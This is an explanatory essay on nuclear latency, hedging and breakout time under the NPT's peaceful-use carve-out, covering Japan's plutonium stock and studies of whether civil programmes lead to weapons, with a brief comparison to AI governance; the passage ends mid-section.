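# Latent weapons pathways from civil programmes and the limits of peaceful-use carve-outs

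## What are latent weapons capability and peaceful-use carve-outs?

A state has latent weapons capability, or latency, when its civil nuclear capabilities would enable it to build a nuclear weapon, whether or not it intends to. The standard example is a uranium enrichment plant. The plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction in most reactors, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to the few per cent that power-station fuel needs. A state can own such a plant legally, run it for decades and open it to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The same machines could enrich the uranium much further, to the level a weapon requires. John Carlson, in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, finds no inherent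 technical barrier to this in any established enrichment technology, and singles out centrifuge plants as readily adaptable. He also notes that producing highly enriched uranium is not prohibited as such, so if a state began making it, other governments might lose vital time arguing over the law.

Technology of this kind is dual-use, meaning it serves both civil and military purposes. Governments that want the civil benefit without the weapon usually settle on a peaceful-use carve-out, a rule that permits a weapons-relevant technology as long as its owner uses it for stated non-weapons purposes. The best-known carve-out is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Such a rule governs how a state uses the technology, but the state still has the plant, the stock of material and the trained workforce if its government later decides it wants a weapon.

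### Two routes to fissile material, and what comes after

A nuclear explosive requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment produces the uranium. Plutonium forms in a running reactor's fuel, and a state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. According to Carlson, countries also took up reprocessing for civil reasons, because some kinds of spent fuel do not store well for long or because they expected a new generation of "fast" reactors that would run on plutonium. A state can also get fissile material without making it, by legitimately importing research-reactor fuel or through theft or the black market.

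A state with fissile material still needs to turn it into an explosive device (weaponisation) and to have a means of delivery, usually a ballistic missile. Much of this work is also dual-use. Carlson thinks a single activity may be ambiguous but a combination is much more telling. Inspectors are badly placed to see the combination, though. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014), a summary of a workshop of specialists in Washington, records the point that the IAEA has only a limited mandate over weaponisation work that does not directly involve nuclear material.

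### Latency, hedging and breakout

Hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly. Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03), placed it between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up, and used it to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. A hedging state differs from a latent one in its intentions and in how long it would need to build a weapon. Carlson uses latency to mean that a weapon is possible but some years away. He estimates that a hedging state would need between several weeks and a few years at most, because it has gone beyond making fuel and is doing at least some weaponisation work and acquiring missiles or other delivery systems.

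The nuclear threshold is the stage of hedging closest to a weapon. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They illustrate this with a February 2024 television interview with Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Salehi compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, each of which served its own purpose. In Levite and Dalton's scheme, a state that has produced the fissile cores and other components is past the threshold, even if it has not assembled them.

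Breakout time is a narrower concept. It is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon after deciding to do so, whatever its motive. Building the weapon takes longer. Breakout time depends mainly on the size of the plant and the material already in store. Analysts at the Washington Institute, a think tank, distinguish overt breakout from two less visible approaches. In a "sneak-out", the state makes the material at a secret site. In a "creep-out", it gradually expands production at sites that inspectors already visit, so that it can later break out overtly or divert material. Creep-out is especially difficult for a peaceful-use carve-out to deal with because each step may be lawful.

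Specialists disagree about whether latency can be deliberate. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate unintentionally, with no plan for a weapons option. Carlson allows that it can be deliberate, since a government may build an enrichment plant partly because its neighbours might later turn hostile. The broader usage seems better. Levite and Dalton themselves report that many South Korean politicians are urging their country to pursue "nuclear latency", by which they openly mean a capability to develop nuclear weapons. It would be odd to adopt a definition under which these politicians are misusing the word. The broader definition also lets an outsider call a state latent on the evidence of its plants, without first having to establish its government's intentions.

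Time and intention can also come apart. Levite and Dalton think that Japan, which has had much of the necessary technology since the 1970s, could probably develop nuclear weapons within a matter of months, yet they see little public evidence of active plans to do so. On the calendar alone Japan looks close to the threshold, and on intention it looks latent. (Carlson is more sceptical about the calendar. He calls the common line that Japan is "just a screwdriver turn away" simplistic, because it skips weaponisation and delivery.)

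Carlson thinks that outsiders can judge a state's intention fairly objectively, from facts such as whether the state lies in a region of tension or has a protective ally. He concedes that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil justification. But Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates and academic studies have been too alarmist, and that they have often found a desire for weapons in states that had little or none, because analysts did not seriously consider other reasons for the same activity. If he is right, a rule that depends on a state's purpose will miss some hedgers and accuse some states that only wanted reactors. Such a rule would not have to sort a huge number of states, since Carlson lists ten, besides the nine with nuclear weapons, that have demonstrated enrichment, reprocessing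 or both.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments saw the problem before the first nuclear power station existed. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international controls, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

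The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the obvious scheme, in which nations would outlaw atomic weapons but continue developing atomic energy for themselves under international inspection. They wrote that peaceful and military development are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so the real assurance under such a scheme would be each nation's word, which rivals would not trust.

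The consultants argued against relying on inspection because inspectors would have to follow every stage from raw material to weapon and know the work as thoroughly as the operators did. But an agency that only inspects does no research of its own and falls behind the science, and its staff cannot look for a method they have never heard of. The consultants also cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, an early type of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors, and they doubted that first-rate people would want a job made up of auditing and hunting for bad faith. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives most weight to a political argument. As long as nations own plants that they could turn to weapons work, each will suspect the others, and that suspicion is a strong incentive to start weapons work in secret.

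The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system, but they wanted to reduce what inspectors had to cover. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would take over the activities they termed "intrinsically dangerous" and leave the rest to nations. If only the Authority may run an enrichment plant, for example, an inspector who finds a national one has found a violation and need not determine what the plant is for. Their whole case rested on reasoning rather than experience, since nobody had yet run a nuclear inspectorate.

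Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch demanded that violators face certain punishment, which no Security Council member could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the weapons first and discuss verification only afterwards, and he refused any change to the veto. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan on 31 December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of being adopted because the Soviet Union could veto it in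 the Security Council.

The 1946 plan would have taken dangerous work out of national hands, but by 1953 the United States was proposing to leave it there and help countries with peaceful uses. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the American monopoly had ended years before and that other countries would eventually learn what the first few knew. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would distribute it for agriculture, medicine and electricity. He said a great virtue of this proposal was that governments could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

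The agency he wanted is the IAEA, whose *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* came into force on 29 July 1957. Its members gave it two jobs, to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance to further any military purpose. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At first they covered only what the agency itself supplied or supervised, and anything else that states asked it to cover.

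Carl Robichaud writes in *Asterisk* that many countries were planning or building enrichment and reprocessing plants around 1960, and that American nuclear trade under the Atoms for Peace programme accelerated this. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union foresaw the same prospect and worked together on a treaty, which states began signing on 1 July 1968.

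The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* divides its parties in two. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The bargain between them is in five articles:

- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
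- Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.
- Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, and every party undertakes to export such material, and equipment specially designed for it, to them only under those safeguards.
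- Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in conformity with Articles I and II, and undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
- Under Article VI, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Article IV, the NPT's peaceful-use carve-out, does not mention specific technologies, so it neither expressly permits nor excludes enrichment and reprocessing. Carlson reports that British officials warned their American counterparts during the negotiations that centrifuge enrichment put the treaty's aims at serious risk, but the negotiators left the wording of Article IV unchanged. The specialists at Pilat's workshop recognised that the NPT allows both latency and hedging, and one of them argued that it could not otherwise have entered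 into force and won wide acceptance. Carlson agrees that the treaty allows latency but disputes that it allows hedging. States still disagree about the limits of Article IV.

### Why people bring artificial intelligence into it

People who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on this history, and their arguments use a few technical terms. The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer sets these numbers by training the model, which means running it on enormous quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that changes how a finished model behaves, for example to improve its legal drafting or to stop it refusing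 certain requests.

The finished weights are a computer file. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send in questions, so it can monitor them and cut some of them off. Or it can publish the file, making the model open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Other people then do the inference and fine-tuning on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Developers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

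Like an enrichment plant, an AI model can serve opposite ends. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. The nuclear record looks encouraging at first glance. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and Robichaud takes this as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread widely. He wrote this in 2023, soon after OpenAI's founders suggested that efforts to build superintelligence would probably eventually need something like an IAEA.

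Robichaud's more specific reason for the comparison is that both technologies have a choke point. Controls on nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material because it is the hardest thing to get and comes from a small number of conspicuous plants. For AI, he thinks the scarce input is most likely compute, because training a leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars when he wrote, and outsiders can locate and observe the server clusters used for it. He cautions that the comparison has limits. An observer who has found a cluster will struggle to tell whether its owner is using it for good or ill, and many people who worry about AI fear a powerful civil system that does not do what its makers intended as much as they fear a military one.

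## How does a civil fuel cycle shorten the route to a nuclear weapon?

Fissile material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to get, and a civil fuel cycle (the chain of plants that makes reactor fuel and handles it after use) takes a state most of the way to obtaining it. Enriching uranium for power stations already takes most of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Ordinary power reactors unavoidably produce plutonium, and a state that reprocesses the spent fuel ends up with a stock of separated plutonium.

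### Why most of the enrichment effort comes early

The standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium is the separative work unit (SWU), and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year. The effort does not rise in step with the percentage of uranium-235. By Carlson's figures, uranium at 5 per cent, roughly what a power station burns, has had about 70 per cent of the work needed for weapons grade. Uranium at just under 20 per cent has had 90 per cent of it. (His footnotes speak of the "enrichment level", but weapons grade is usually around 90 per cent uranium-235, so he can only mean effort.)

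An enrichment plant removes most of the unwanted uranium in the first few percentage points of enrichment. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and nearly all the others are the heavier uranium-238, which the plant has to remove. Assuming for simplicity that it loses no uranium-235, the plant must remove about 860 of the 993 heavier atoms to reach 5 per cent, about 105 more to reach 20 per cent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent. These shares follow the same pattern as Carlson's but do not match them, because atoms removed are not the same thing as SWU.

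A stockpile of reactor fuel gives a state a head start on enriching uranium for a weapon. If the state has enough uranium at 5 per cent, about three-tenths of the work remains, and if it has enough at just under 20 per cent, about a tenth remains. The IAEA classes everything below 20 per cent as low-enriched, so a state can do about nine-tenths of the work without making any highly enriched uranium. Carlson therefore sees a warning sign when a state holds more low-enriched uranium than its reactors need, in a form ready for further enrichment, or produces it close to the 20 per cent line. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted both practices.

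### How breakout time shrinks as the plant grows

Carlson uses the same deal to illustrate breakout time. It left Iran with an enrichment capacity that would have needed about 12 months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Iranian spokesmen had indicated that they eventually wanted a capacity of one million SWU a year, which is 200 times as large. Carlson writes that a plant of that size would cut the time to as little as two days. He appears to have simply divided a year by 200, which gives 1.8 days.

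Carlson also reports the general industry view that an enrichment programme pays only if it supplies at least 20 reactors, which takes around three million SWU a year. He gives no breakout time for a plant of that size, but it can be calculated with the same scaling.

| Enrichment capacity | SWU a year | Multiple of the 2015 limit | Time to make fissile material for one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
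| Iran under the 2015 deal | 5,000 | 1 | about 12 months (Carlson) |
| Iran's stated ambition | 1,000,000 | 200 | about 2 days (Carlson) |
| Smallest economic plant | 3,000,000 | 600 | about 15 hours (arithmetic from Carlson's figures) |

The 15 hours in the last line assumes that the time falls in exact proportion to capacity, that the state turns the whole plant over to weapons material, and that it starts from the same stock of uranium as in the 12-month case. It is not a realistic forecast, because it allows no time for converting the plant or for the uranium to pass through it. The assumption about stocks, however, makes the estimate too long, because a commercial plant would normally hold far more low-enriched uranium than the deal allowed Iran. The exact number of hours hardly matters for policy because, as Carlson points out about the two-day case, governments might still be deliberating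 when the state finished, even if inspectors detected the misuse immediately.

Large enrichment plants have short breakout times because a reactor needs far more enrichment than a bomb does. Three million separative work units (SWU) a year for 20 reactors is 150,000 SWU per reactor. Iran's capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would have met about a thirtieth of one reactor's annual needs, but it could have produced enough material for a weapon in a year.

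The enrichment plant with the best civil case also has the shortest breakout time, so a good civil case offers no reassurance about what the plant could do. A small plant raises doubts about its purpose because its owner could buy the fuel more cheaply abroad, and Carlson counts an enrichment programme out of proportion to a state's reactors as a sign of bad intentions. But a plant big enough to be economic leaves other governments almost no warning time. Whether a weak civil case puts a plant outside the treaty's protection is a separate, legal question.

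### Plutonium from spent fuel

Plutonium needs no enrichment. It forms when uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel with intensely radioactive waste that makes it very hard to steal or use. Reprocessing removes that obstacle by separating the plutonium from the waste. A state that keeps a store of separated plutonium already has fissile material, so its breakout time, strictly defined as the time needed to *produce* enough for one weapon, is zero. The state would still need time to remove the material from safeguards and make a weapon with it.

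The amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon is small compared with the tonnes of plutonium that a national plutonium industry handles. The IAEA uses a planning figure called a "significant quantity", the amount of material from which a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

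The type of reactor and how its operators run it affect the quality of the plutonium. Weapons designers prefer plutonium that is almost all one isotope, plutonium-239, and other isotopes build up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. According to Carlson, weapons-grade plutonium is commonly defined as at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, while the plutonium in normal power-reactor spent fuel is typically around 55 per cent. Fuel removed early, called low burn-up fuel, is therefore more useful for weapons, but the operator gives up most of the energy it could have produced.

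Carlson names three kinds of reactor that can readily produce low burn-up fuel: those that can be refuelled while running, large "research" reactors, and fast breeder reactors. Most ordinary power reactors have to shut down for refuelling, so repeatedly removing fuel early would be conspicuous. He suggests watching for signs of this, such as unscheduled fuel discharges that the operator puts down to "technical" reasons. He also thinks that a state with a stock of low burn-up fuel has a path to a weapon even without a reprocessing plant, because building a small one later would be much easier than developing enrichment. A count of states with enrichment or reprocessing plants would leave out this path.

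Plutonium from power reactors is still a safeguards concern despite its mixed isotopes, and the 8-kilogram figure applies to it as well as to purer material.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan is the usual example of a latent state, mainly because of its plutonium. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), put the country's separated plutonium at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Only 9.9 tonnes of that was in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. About 201 tonnes more remained unseparated in spent fuel in Japan.

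*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (AP, 2026) describes Japan's plutonium stockpile as large enough to arm thousands of atomic bombs. At 8 kilograms each, the stockpile amounts to about 5,500 significant quantities, but the government could quickly seize only the part in Japan, about 1,240. Even that material is far from ready for use in a bomb. Much of it is in fuel assemblies or in powder that mixes plutonium with uranium, and only about two-thirds of the plutonium consists of isotopes that the Cabinet Office counts as fissile.

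No other country without nuclear weapons reports a civil plutonium stock similar to Japan's. Common guidelines for publishing these holdings cover nine countries, and the Cabinet Office lists figures for eight of them for the end of 2024 (China had not reported any). Of the four without nuclear weapons, Japan held 8.6 tonnes at home, while Germany, Belgium and Switzerland each held little or none. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025, but its domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of finished fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station.

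Japan says it reprocesses spent fuel because it has few energy resources of its own. It wants to recover plutonium and uranium and use them again, which it says will also reduce the volume and toxicity of the waste. AP reports that a reactor designed to reuse plutonium, a key part of the plan, failed. The country's only experimental fast reactor, Joyo, has been idle since 2007, and Jiji Press reported in April, in *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*, that its operator had postponed the restart for a second time. For now, Japan can reuse the plutonium only in ordinary reactors, a few of which can burn MOX fuel, a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. They used none of the plutonium stock in 2025.

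Construction of the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, began in 1993, with completion first planned for 1997 (Suzuki, *Rokkasho redux*, 2023). Trial runs between 2006 and 2008 revealed technical problems. In August 2024 the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, announced the 27th postponement. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributed this delay largely to the nuclear regulator's doubts about the earthquake-resistant design (*Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027*, 2024).

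The current deadline for completing the plant is the end of March 2027. In *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), Jiji Press quoted the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, as saying completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government's spokesman insisted that the date was unchanged. The governor is probably right. Kansai Electric's progress report to Fukui Prefecture (2026) said in June that preparing an amended application to the regulator would take another three to four months, which leaves roughly half a year for approval, remaining construction and inspections. In late July, Japan Nuclear Fuel's progress sheet (2026) still listed work on protection against tornadoes, fires, flooding and severe accidents. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a mid-September article reposted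 by nuclear-news, said the whole reprocessing policy lacked a clear path forward.

If Rokkasho does open, the stock will probably grow before it shrinks. The operator plans to recover the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, according to *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). That would be 400 significant quantities a year, in a flow that is difficult to measure accurately. Japanese reactors are due to use about 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026, up to another 0.7 tonnes in 2027, and none in 2028. Recovered plutonium takes about four years to become fuel and reach a power station, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026). The commission expects the stock to reach as much as 45.0 tonnes by March 2029, although the government's official policy is to reduce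 it and to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose.

None of this shows that Japan wants a bomb. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities. It can draw that conclusion only for states that have accepted its wider inspection powers. The plutonium stock built up because power companies paid for reprocessing in the expectation of reactors that failed or arrived late. But Japan shows two of the warning signs on Carlson's list, since it has more plutonium than it needs for fuel and is in a region of tension. He does not accuse it of hedging, because he also gives weight to its alliance with the United States and its long-standing commitment against nuclear weapons. He notes, however, that some Japanese politicians have spoken of keeping the fuel cycle to preserve a weapons option, including Satoshi Morimoto before he became defence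 minister. A later government that agreed with them would have access to the same plutonium.

### What breakout time leaves out

Carlson objects that the line about Japan and the screwdriver skips weaponisation and delivery, and the same objection applies to any breakout figure. A store of plutonium is one component, not yet in the right form, and the state would still have to develop and test the non-nuclear parts. Some commentators think Japan could manage delivery quickly because its space programme is a source of missile technology, but a satellite launcher does not include a warhead that survives re-entry. Levite and Dalton guess that Japan would need months, which is already very fast but still much longer than any breakout time for a country with tonnes of separated plutonium.

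A full nuclear test may not be necessary. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* notes that some states have acquired nuclear weapons without a verified test. A state that skips testing is less certain that its weapons will work, and its adversaries may doubt them too, so whether the timetable should include a test depends on what the government wants the weapons for.

A government must also decide to build the weapon. The same article cites an estimate that after China's first test in 1964, India was perhaps 6 to 18 months from being technically able to follow, if its government gave the order. India tested its first device in 1974. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, criticises technical estimates of latency because they usually assume a government that wants the bomb urgently and a bureaucracy able to carry out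 the plan. Real governments often lack either the urgency or the capable bureaucracy.

Because of these omissions, breakout time mostly underestimates how long a state will take to get a weapon. It is still useful, because a state can do the design work and build the missiles before it produces or diverts fissile material. Carlson warns that a state prepared in this way might turn diverted plutonium into weapons before anyone could effectively intervene. Breakout time is better understood as a measure of warning. Inspectors watch nuclear material at declared sites most closely, and are least likely to see the preparations that would shorten the rest of the route.

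### The people and suppliers behind the plants

A civil programme also leaves a state with engineers who have run reactors, chemists used to handling radioactive material, and firms that know how to make or buy specialised equipment. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* argues that the more developed a country's fuel cycle, the bigger its head start if its leaders decide to build a weapon. It is harder to say how much of that head start comes from expertise and how much from material.

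People have often exaggerated what countries can do with their nuclear expertise. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, but that they would need the fissile material. Sagan reports that within a year Greenpeace was attributing to ElBaradei the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. This version left out the need for fissile material, which is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain.

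Academic measures of latency made a similar mistake. A widely used dataset compiled by Richard Stoll counted 48 states as able to build nuclear weapons in 1992. It used indicators such as steel output, nitric acid production and years of experience with a research reactor, and it took the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions as a sign that a country had explosives and electronics specialists. It assumed that any state could buy uranium. North Korea did not make the list, although inspectors had found that it had removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its reactor. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before the first North Korean test. Sagan's examples are a good reason to look at a country's enrichment and reprocessing plants and its stocks before considering its general industrial skill.

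A state can have an enrichment or reprocessing plant without mastering the technology. Iraq and Libya both appear in a dataset of countries with such facilities, and both failed to build a bomb. How much a state learns also depends on how it acquired the plant. Carlson reports that the established enrichment suppliers, the European company Urenco and Russia's Tenex, sell plants only on a "black box" basis, so the customer can run the machines without learning how to make them. A state that develops its own centrifuges spends much more and has more trouble finding components, but it ends up with people who could build a second plant.

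A civil programme and a secret weapons programme can look alike when they seek components, since both need some of the same specialised equipment and materials. The main supplier countries coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a state that they refuse may turn to the black market. The best-known black-market network, built around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, helped spread centrifuge technology. Carlson considers illicit buying a strong sign of undeclared work, because no genuine power programme would accept the cost and the damage to its reputation. Dependence on foreign suppliers can also restrain a government, which risks losing fuel and parts for its power stations if others catch it working on a weapon. That restraint weakens as the country learns to make these things itself, and once it no longer needs to buy them, export controls have little effect.

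## How often have civil nuclear programmes led to weapons?

Ten states have obtained nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have at some time had a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. The ten are among the 32, so a little under a third of the states that could make fissile material obtained nuclear weapons. That share is a poor guide to the risk from civil programmes, because some of the 32 built their plants for weapons from the beginning.

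Whitlark and Mehta say that five of the other 22 states (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme and that the remaining 17 had one at some point. If so, purely civil fuel cycles are rare, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a weapons programme. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses a stricter standard from the political scientist Christopher Way, under which a state "pursues" nuclear weapons only if it takes an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology with no other use. By this standard Germany, Italy, Japan, Romania, Sweden and Yugoslavia never pursued nuclear weapons, yet none of them is among Whitlark and Mehta's five. The 17 therefore seem to include several states that only considered the idea.

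Researchers who count latent states start from lists of individual plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, introduced a dataset that covers 1939 to 2012 and lists enrichment and reprocessing plants in 31 countries. (The extra state in Whitlark and Mehta's count is probably Spain, which Miller leaves out when he lists the dataset's unarmed countries with nuclear power.) Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* has an entry for each of 253 plants, giving its country, process, and dates of construction and operation. It also records whether the plant had a military purpose and whether the owner had foreign help or may have built it in secret.

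The dataset includes small plants, such as Yugoslavia's reprocessing facility at a research institute outside Belgrade. A study that treats latency as either present or absent therefore puts Yugoslavia in 1966 in the same category as Japan, which has tonnes of plutonium.

### Civil assistance and the bomb

Miller groups the usual reasons for expecting nuclear power to spread weapons under means, motivation and political cover. The means are the trained engineers and the plutonium. The motivation can come from the nuclear bureaucracy that a power programme creates, which may later lobby for a weapons programme to enlarge its own budget. The political cover is the innocent explanation a power programme gives a government for buying an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

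Some Cold War writers went further and argued that states build the bomb because the technology exists. *Theorising Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Ogilvie-White, 1998) explains that scholars dropped this idea because many technically capable states decided against nuclear weapons, while some less advanced states developed the capability or obtained what they needed from foreign suppliers.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, made a weaker claim, that civil assistance makes proliferation more likely. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to supply another country with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training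 scientists or supplying a research reactor. His case studies, India and Pakistan, show that civil aid can end up serving a weapons programme, but both countries had a hostile neighbour, so it is hard to separate the effect of the aid from that of the threat.

Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower set of transfers, which he called sensitive nuclear assistance. According to Miller, these are transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that they are an important determinant of which states get nuclear weapons. He and three other scholars also responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in *International Security* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

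Kroenig's result and Fuhrmann's can both be true, but they imply different policies for suppliers. If the danger is confined to sensitive transfers, a country can export power stations fairly safely as long as it does not export enrichment or reprocessing technology. Fuhrmann thinks no assistance is "proliferation-proof" and urges suppliers to reconsider whether to help with civil programmes at all.

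### A direct test of nuclear power

Miller objects that a cooperation agreement is a poor measure of a nuclear power programme. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller's list of these countries includes Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued nuclear weapons by Way's standard. The two authors' findings may therefore be compatible, since agreements could be associated with weapons programmes partly because of countries that never built a power station.

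For his own test, Miller recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it began pursuing weapons the following year. The one-year gap reduces the risk of mistaking a reactor that resulted from a weapons programme for one that helped cause it. He then compared how often weapons programmes succeeded and how the United States responded to them. Except in the first row of the table, an energy programme means a power reactor in operation or under construction.

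| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded, from 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
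| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows give opposite results because they depend on a handful of countries. Miller's percentages and sample sizes imply that only about 15 weapons programmes started in the whole period. One started in a country that already had a power reactor running (Argentina), and about four, including Argentina's, started in countries with a reactor running or under construction.

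In the second row, the chance is two and a half times as high for countries with an energy programme. Miller calculates that a gap this large would arise by luck about one time in ten if there were no real difference. But countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised than most, which could itself make a weapons programme more likely. He therefore ran nine regressions, combining three ways of measuring an energy programme with three sets of other factors. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of them, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. When he used his broadest measure of an energy programme and allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were still 40 per cent higher for countries with a programme. In the same model, basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

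Miller acknowledges that tests on so few events have limited power to detect an effect. Removing just Iran, whose power programme was dormant when it began weapons work, moved his most worrying result well away from statistical significance. His reassuring results also warrant caution because they rest on so few events. They show that there is no good evidence of a large effect from nuclear power, but they don't rule one out.

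The success rates also depend on how countries are classified and which weapons programmes are counted. Miller puts North Korea among the countries without an energy programme, although a foreign consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in the early 2000s. Reclassifying it would change the rates to 5 of 10 for countries with an energy programme and 2 of 7 for those without. If Miller's classification of North Korea is kept but a different researcher's list of weapons programmes is used, countries without an energy programme have the higher success rate, at 60 per cent compared with 50 per cent for those with one.

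### Which came first?

All these studies face the problem that governments choose whether to acquire nuclear technology. If states that want weapons seek civil technology first, civil technology and weapons will be correlated in the data even if the technology has no effect on any state's decision to pursue weapons.

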